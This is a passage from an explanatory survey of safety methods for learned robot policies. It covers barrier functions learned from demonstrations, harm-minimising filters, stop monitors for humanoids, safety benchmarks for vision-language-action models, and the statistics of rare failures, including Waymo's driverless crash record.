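Demonstrations can define failure if people show the robot what feels too close to danger. SECURE, the method by Yang and colleagues, collects two kinds of examples: *safe states*, which come from ordinary demonstrations, and *near-dangerous states*, which the robot would have to pass through before any real harm. The user can demonstrate near-dangerous states without anyone being hit or scalded. For a robot that serves coffee, the user moves an arm around the stationary robot to show which distances are too small, and tilts the cup to show which angles are too steep.

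A neural network learns a function $h$ that is positive for the safe states and negative for the near-dangerous ones. While the robot operates, SECURE samples a batch of actions from a policy learned by inverse reinforcement learning. It predicts the result of each action and keeps the actions that satisfy the step-by-step barrier condition. The robot carries out the average of these actions if that average is also safe, and otherwise the safe action closest to the average. If the batch contains too few safe actions, SECURE samples more widely.

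Yang and colleagues compared SECURE with AIRL, the method that had trained its policy, but without a barrier.

| Task | Runs with danger, AIRL | With SECURE | Successful runs, AIRL | With SECURE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Driving among 16 randomly moving cars (simulated) | 75.4% | 4.2% | 46.8% | 49.2% |
| Pushing a block without toppling it (simulated) | 31.3% | 0% | 52.9% | 96.6% |
| Cutting food near a person's arm (real robot) | 100% | 0% | 80% | 90% |

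The cutting test had only ten runs per method, so SECURE's true rate of contact with the arm could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

Twelve people then taught a robot to place a coffee cup while they fetched a book nearby. Each gave all their demonstrations in less than an hour. Their average safety rating was highest when the barrier was learned from their own examples and the policy from everyone's, but the differences were not statistically significant. One participant felt the robot was aiming the cup at their face when the barrier was learned from everyone's examples, while another found the robot too cautious with that barrier.

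SECURE needs a fair number of near-dangerous examples. In the block-pushing task, the barrier became too permissive when there was less than one such example for every four safe states. Yang and colleagues also report good results with up to half of the labels flipped. This is hard to explain, because flipping half the labels at random removes all information about which states are dangerous.

Training fixes the sign of $h$ in the recorded states but doesn't ensure that a robot can always satisfy the barrier condition. The coffee robot stood still while participants showed it safe and unsafe arm positions, so these examples don't show how much earlier a fast arm has to slow down. SECURE also assumes that every state in a task demonstration is safe, and it needs a model of how actions change the state. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SECURE cannot absolutely guarantee safety, and that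 asking people for near-dangerous examples may be unacceptable in driving.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* describes a way to learn a barrier without unsafe examples. The method requires safe demonstrations, a model of the robot's motion, and a reference controller that pursues the goal but ignores safety. It infers a forbidden region from where the expert departs from what this controller would do. It then labels simulated runs as safe or unsafe using this region and trains a neural barrier function on the labels. Unlike SECURE's training, this training also rewards barriers that satisfy the condition along safe runs.

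The table compares the resulting filter in four simulated tests with a filter that learned from the true labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe.

| Collision rate | ROCBF | Inferred labels | True labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple robot that can stop at once | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car with a fixed speed | 69.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
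| Quadrotor | 75.0% | 17.1% | 1.5% |

The quadrotor collided much more often when the filter had to infer what was unsafe than when it learned from the true labels. A shortcut that speeds up training caused some of the extra collisions, and without it the collision rate was 9.3%. The experts were controllers with barriers of their own, so the tests do not show how well the method works with human demonstrations. A person who departs from the reference controller for reasons other than safety would make the filter too cautious.

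### When every available action causes harm

A robot that can brake at no more than 2 m/s² cannot avoid a collision if it is moving at 2 m/s and is 0.6 m from a person. With $\kappa$ = 1 per second, the barrier condition requires braking at 2.4 m/s², so the filter's optimization problem has no solution, and a programmer has to decide what the robot does instead.

In *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), a household robot learns a task from a single video of a person. It tries variations of the person's movements, but first checks each one with networks that predict collisions, excessive force and other failures. If none looks safe, the robot returns to an earlier state and tries a different approach or grip. Going back helps a robot arm stuck in front of a drawer, but not a vehicle moving too fast to stop.

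FAITH, the method by Zhang and colleagues, is designed for situations where harm is unavoidable. It measures harm with a function that is positive during a violation and grows with its size. A network estimates $Q_h(s,a)$, the worst harm that will occur if the robot takes action $a$ and then does its best to limit the damage. Another network, the filter, learns to turn the policy's action $a_{\text{policy}}$ into an action $a$ that minimizes

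$$\lVert a - a_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\ Q_h(s,a) + \delta\big)$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin and $\lambda$ is large. If safe actions exist, the result is close to the nearest of them. If none exists, the second term dominates, and the filter chooses an action with nearly the lowest predicted harm. The robot needs no separate emergency mode.

The task policy trains with the filter in place and receives only the task reward, so it can adapt to the filter's corrections, unlike the vision-language-action model in AEGIS. On a simulated driving task, training the policy without the filter's corrections cut its reward by more than half.

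Zhang and colleagues first tested FAITH on the object that moves along a line. In 350 of 4,096 random starting states, the object was already moving too fast to stay within its limits. FAITH braked immediately in these cases, and its average overshoot matched that of the best possible controller.

They then simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints near zones that represented people. They ran each condition 4,096 times and counted a run as safe if no part of the robot entered a zone. When the robot only had to walk, it stayed out of the zones in 80.37% of runs without a filter. With FAITH, it stayed out in 99.95% of runs and kept 97% of its reward. A simpler barrier, which treats the robot as a point that can change its velocity instantly, was just as safe on its cautious settings but lost more reward.

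In a harder test, the robot received a push at the start. It stayed out of the zones in 21.5% of runs without a filter, 84.5% with the best version of the simpler barrier, and 85.5% with FAITH. The difference between the two filters could be due to chance. In the runs where every method failed, the robot's body reached 15 cm into the zone on average with FAITH and 25 cm without a filter. After a strong push, FAITH stopped balancing the robot and made it fall away from the zone.

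These results depend on how Zhang and colleagues define harm. They measure it by how far the robot enters a zone, so a slow touch and a violent blow that reach the same depth count as equally bad. They acknowledge that this measure leaves out impact force and human injury. The measure has to rank outcomes as well as rule them out, and a constraint inferred from safe demonstrations cannot rank them. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated FAITH on a real humanoid, using boxes in place of a person, but did not measure how often it failed.

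### Whether a humanoid can stop

The warehouse robot can safely brake and stand still as a last resort, but a humanoid needs power to keep its balance, as Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains. An emergency stop that cuts the power makes it collapse, possibly onto someone, so it has to move into a stable standing position first. Even that movement can be dangerous if people are close by, the floor is slippery or the robot is holding something.

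*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), by Sun, Pan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the engineering company Siemens, defines a state as *safe-stoppable* if a fixed stopping routine has a high enough probability of bringing the robot to its standing position without a fall or a forbidden collision. This is stricter than staying outside the backward reachable tube, because a state may fail the test even though a better routine could have saved the robot. However, it describes what will happen when someone presses the button.

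Their method, PRISM, trains a neural network to estimate this probability. Each training example requires a complete simulated stop, and most stops from ordinary states succeed, so random sampling would produce few informative failures. PRISM therefore works in rounds:

1. The robot performs its normal task, and a simulator runs the stopping routine from a sample of the states it passes through.
2. The network learns from whether each stop succeeded.
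3. The computer finds the kinds of states in which the network's predictions are worst.
4. The next round takes more of its samples from such states.

Each simulated stop either succeeds or fails, but training with the standard loss teaches the network to predict the probability of success. Sun and colleagues start the simulations from states logged on the real robot, which removes simulation errors up to the moment of the stop. They report that the targeted sampling reduced the number of unsafe states mistaken for safe ones with the same number of simulations. They also used the monitor on a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid robot.

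The monitor can trigger a stop when the estimated probability of stopping safely falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, a robot whose chances decline gradually will stop while a safe stop is still likely. If a worker suddenly steps close and the probability drops from 99% to 20%, the monitor detects the danger only after stopping has become unsafe, and it cannot provide an alternative to stopping. The estimates apply only to the task, surroundings and stopping routine used in training. For now, the researchers use PRISM to warn a human operator. They expect that humanoids could later use it themselves to spend less time in states from which they cannot stop safely.

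## Comparing the methods on the same tasks and counting rare failures

Researchers usually test a safety method on tasks they chose themselves, which makes it hard to compare methods by their collision rates. *SafeDojo* compares seven ways of controlling the same simulated robot arm on 16 tasks from SafeLIBERO, the benchmark on which Hu and colleagues tested their AEGIS filter. The arm has to put a bowl on a plate, for example, or drop a carton of orange juice into a basket, without touching an obstacle. On Level I the obstacle is close to the target, and on Level II it is further away but in the arm's path.

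Every method starts from the same vision-language-action model, which learned from collision-free demonstrations. AEGIS adds a barrier-function filter to it. The other methods continue training the model by trial and error on Level I. PPO trains it in an ordinary simulator and optimises only reward, while SafeVLA also uses the simulator but adds a safety budget. WMPO and WoVR train it inside a learned video model and also optimise only reward. SafeDojo's own method uses a video model and a safety budget.

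The first three columns of figures are for Level I. The real-robot tests used five other tasks, with ten trials per task.

| Method | Task completed | No collision | Both | Both, Level II | Both, real robot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Demonstrations only | 52.1% | 63.9% | 39.0% | 43.4% | 10% |
| AEGIS | 32.4% | 81.5% | 28.5% | 30.5% | 16% |
| PPO | 54.1% | 61.4% | 39.9% | 43.3% | 14% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 36% |
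| WMPO | 60.6% | 64.4% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 18% |
| WoVR | 50.6% | 59.5% | 37.6% | 44.0% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 72.8% | 53.3% | 49.6% | 70% |

With the filter, the arm had the fewest collisions but also completed the fewest tasks. On one two-object placement task, it avoided the obstacle in every trial without ever finishing. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the same filter had raised the success rate of a different model, π0.5, on three of four task sets. The filter's effect on success therefore seems to depend heavily on the policy it is applied to, or on how well the researchers set up the filter.

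Of the methods that practiced for reward alone, PPO and WMPO collided about as often as the original model, which had only seen demonstrations, and WoVR collided slightly more often. The two methods with a safety budget avoided more collisions than the original model and also completed more tasks. Avoiding collisions seems to have helped with the task, as in the tests of AEGIS on π0.5.

### How SafeDojo learns from imagined collisions

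SafeDojo's policy proposes eight actions at a time, and the video model predicts the next eight camera images. One network scores each image for task success. A second, smaller network estimates the probability of touching the obstacle at each step. From the same starting image, the method imagines 16 runs and gives run $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r} - \eta\,\frac{c_i - \bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

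$r_i$ is the run's average success score and $c_i$ is its safety cost. Bars denote averages over the 16 runs, and sigmas denote standard deviations. Training makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. The weight $\eta$ is a Lagrange multiplier, as in SafeVLA, and the budget for the average cost is 0.2.

The cost $c_i$ is the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities in the run, so a short collision still produces a high cost in a long, otherwise safe run. If an imagined run has 240 steps, and the predicted probability of contact is 90% in 16 of them and zero in the rest, the average over the whole run is only 6%, but $c_i$ is 90%.

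On recordings kept out of training, the contact network ranked a step with contact above a step without contact 91% to 97% of the time. But on the task the researchers used for tuning, the arm hit the obstacle in 28% of test runs, even though the predicted cost ended at about half the budget.

### Advantages in the comparison

SafeDojo tuned its method by trying several starting values of $\eta$ on one Level I task that also counts towards its final result. Safe success on that task was 38% at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. SafeDojo chose 0.2, and the same 58% appears in its final results. It describes no similar search for the competing methods.

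SafeDojo and WMPO also trained a separate policy for each task, whereas WoVR had to use one policy for each set of four tasks. SafeDojo's video model and contact network learned from 750 recorded collisions per set, which the model trained only on demonstrations did not have. These collisions gave SafeDojo no advantage over SafeVLA, because SafeVLA had 4,282 unsafe runs while training for one of the sets.

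On Level II, where the obstacle positions were new, SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA almost vanished. All the single-task results are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 runs per task and 800 per level. If so, SafeDojo led by one run. SafeVLA had slightly more collision-free runs on Level II, 75.9% compared with 73.8%.

The real-robot result is better evidence for SafeDojo. SafeDojo completed the task without touching a box in 35 of 50 trials, compared with 18 for SafeVLA, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. WoVR completed the task in 33 trials but touched a box in 22 of those. No method used recordings of real collisions, so SafeDojo must have learned to avoid the boxes from simulated collisions.

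### Writing safety rules that a computer can score

SafeDojo counts a light touch and a violent blow as the same failure. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also measures how badly a robot breaks a rule. It applies eight rules to existing benchmark tasks without changing the tasks. The rules limit contact force, the tilt and slipping of a held object, the movement of other objects, the torque in the robot's joints, and contact between parts of the robot.

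The rules are in *signal temporal logic*, a version of temporal logic for continuous measurements. The rule that contact force $F$ must always stay below 200 newtons during a run of length $T$ is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\big(F(t) < 200\big), \qquad \rho = \min_{0 \le t \le T}\big(200 - F(t)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment". The number $\rho$, called the *robustness*, is the smallest margin during the run. It is 50 for a run whose force peaks at 150 N, −1 for a peak of 201 N, and −300 for a peak of 500 N. Other rules have conditions, such as "whenever the arm is carrying the object, its tilt must be below 15°". A run is safe if every applicable rule has a robustness of at least zero.

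Tags on each task determine which rules apply. For example, the tilt rule does not apply when the robot has to push a wine bottle into a rack, because that requires tilting the bottle. Without such exceptions, the benchmark would count correct behaviour as unsafe.

To compare newtons with degrees, Fan and colleagues convert each violation into a severity between 0 and 1:

$$d = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\,-\rho)}{\Delta}\right)$$

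For most rules, $\Delta$ equals the limit. With a limit of 200 N, a peak of 201 N has a severity of 0.005, 300 N has 0.5, and 400 N or more has 1. A run's severity is that of its worst violation. Contact between parts of the robot always has a severity of 1.

### Unsafe successes and how severe they were

The tabletop tests covered 18 policies with 800 runs each. Fifteen of them succeeded in more than 90% of runs on average, but between 18% and 28% of their runs broke a rule. In a simulated kitchen, nine policies had 900 runs each, and between 38% and 56% of their successful runs were unsafe.

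Policies that completed more runs were not necessarily safer. The kitchen policy with the highest success rate, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of its runs but ranked sixth in safety, with 50.1% of runs free of violations. Another policy had 52.0% of its runs free of violations but completed only 43.1%. Some tasks may be hard to complete within the safety rules. When the robot had to move something from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every policy broke at least one rule.

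Most of these violations were far from catastrophic. A run counts as unsafe if the robot moves another object by more than 5 mm, and excessive force on the tabletop typically lasted a single control step, or 0.05 seconds. About 40% of the unsafe successes on the tabletop and 18% of those in the kitchen reached a severity of 1. The next table shows the share of successful runs that count as unsafe under looser limits.

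| Limits | Tabletop | Kitchen |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 19.6% | 45.9% |
| Force up to 500 N | 10.5% | 25.5% |
| Other objects moved up to 50 mm | 13.1% | 45.7% |
| Tilt up to 30° | 18.6% | 41.2% |
| All of these, and twice the joint torque | 2.4% | 19.0% |

The scenes contained no people, so no violation could injure anyone, although the 200 N limit comes from a technical specification for robots that work beside people. A 500 N blow to a cupboard would be more serious if someone's hand were in the way. But the simulator calculates contact only once per step, and Fan and colleagues caution that its force peaks are partly artefacts.

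They also ran 40 trials on a small real arm and judged two of the rules from video. Four of the 26 successful trials were unsafe. In each, the object slipped or fell too early but still landed in the box, which is clumsy but easy to correct.

Safety scores can improve a policy that already succeeds almost every time. Fan and colleagues paired safe and unsafe successes that π0.5 had produced from the same starting position, then trained it to prefer the safe run in each pair. Over three training runs, the average share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while success fell slightly from 99.5% to 98.7%. Copying successful runs without these labels would have treated both runs in each pair as equally good. The policy must still break the safety rule during data collection, which is acceptable if it only nudges a plate but not if it could injure someone.

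### What a clean record can prove

Even a policy that passed every one of these tests could cause rare catastrophes. Suppose a robot has a probability $p$ of failing in each run, and the runs are independent. The probability of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with such a record, at the 95% confidence level, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

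$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, the failure rate could still be 1% after 300 clean runs. Each tabletop policy completed 800 runs, so a perfect record would bound its failure rate at about 0.4%. Showing that a robot injures someone in at most one run in 100 million would take 300 million clean runs, or 41 years for a hundred warehouse robots each making 200 runs a day.

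If one injury occurs, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, so supporting the same claim takes about 470 million runs. Engineers also have to restart the count if they change the policy in any way that could affect safety, because the earlier runs tested the old policy.

The rule assumes that the test runs resemble the conditions in which the robot will work. Three hundred clean runs in an empty aisle provide no evidence about how the robot will respond when a person steps out. Engineers also can't reach 300 million trials by counting each of a robot's ten decisions per second separately. One robot would make that many decisions in less than a year, but a thousand consecutive decisions to drive down the same empty aisle are nearly the same test repeated.

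### Making rare hazards common in simulation

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by making hazards more common in a simulator and then correcting for it. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability of a situation $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator. The estimated failure rate from $n$ simulated runs is

$$\hat p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

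where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. A failure in a situation that the simulator has made 5,000 times too common therefore counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure.

Suppose again that a person steps out in one run out of 10,000 and that the robot hits them in one of every 100 such encounters. The true rate is one collision per million runs, so ordinary testing would need about 100 million runs to produce 100 collisions. If the simulator makes a person step out in half of the runs, 20,000 runs contain about 10,000 encounters and 100 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002/20,000, which is one in a million. Both tests have a typical sampling error of about 10%.

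However, importance sampling corrects only for the frequencies that engineers know they have changed. If people really step out once in 1,000 runs, the estimate is ten times too low. If the simulated floor has too much grip and the robot really hits one person in ten, the estimate is too low by another factor of ten. More simulated runs would make the estimate look more precise without correcting either error. A hazard that the simulator leaves out, such as an oil spill, contributes nothing to the estimate.

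In complicated scenes, a handful of failures may determine the whole estimate. If a scene has 50 independent features and the simulator makes the risky version of each 1.5 times as common, a run with all 50 risky versions has a weight of about one in 640 million, while runs with fewer of them can have far larger weights. Engineers can reduce this problem by changing only the features that matter for safety, but they first have to know which features those are.

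### Waymo's driverless miles

Very few robots have driven, flown or worked in the real world long enough to reveal rare harms. Waymo's robotaxis have, but their record doesn't test imitation alone. Waymo's researchers have combined human driving data with explicit collision penalties, and the record reflects the whole system, including its sensors and maps.

According to Waymo, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. The company's figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A count this small could have been considerably different by chance, but even nine crashes would have been far below 58.

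*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organization, reports similar results from an independent analysis of about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS researchers estimated which of Waymo's reported crashes a human driver would have reported to the police, and found 68% fewer of these than for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% rarer. In Austin, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for humans, but the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other robotaxi companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.

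Even 271 million miles are barely enough to compare death rates. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars had had no fatal crashes over that distance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human average. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 7% chance of covering the same distance without a fatal crash. Waymo's record is strong evidence about injuries in general, but it can't yet show by itself how much rarer deaths are.

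The comparison is also limited to certain kinds of roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. The injury statistics also leave out dangerous mistakes in which no one is hurt. If several of the cars drove into a construction closure without hitting anything, the incident would not appear in these figures, even though workers could have been hurt.

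The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, which may not be true for a fleet of identical cars. Cars running the same software may all make the same mistake at an unusual road closure, whereas human drivers would respond in different ways. Millions of miles without a failure on ordinary streets are then weak evidence of how the fleet will handle such a closure.
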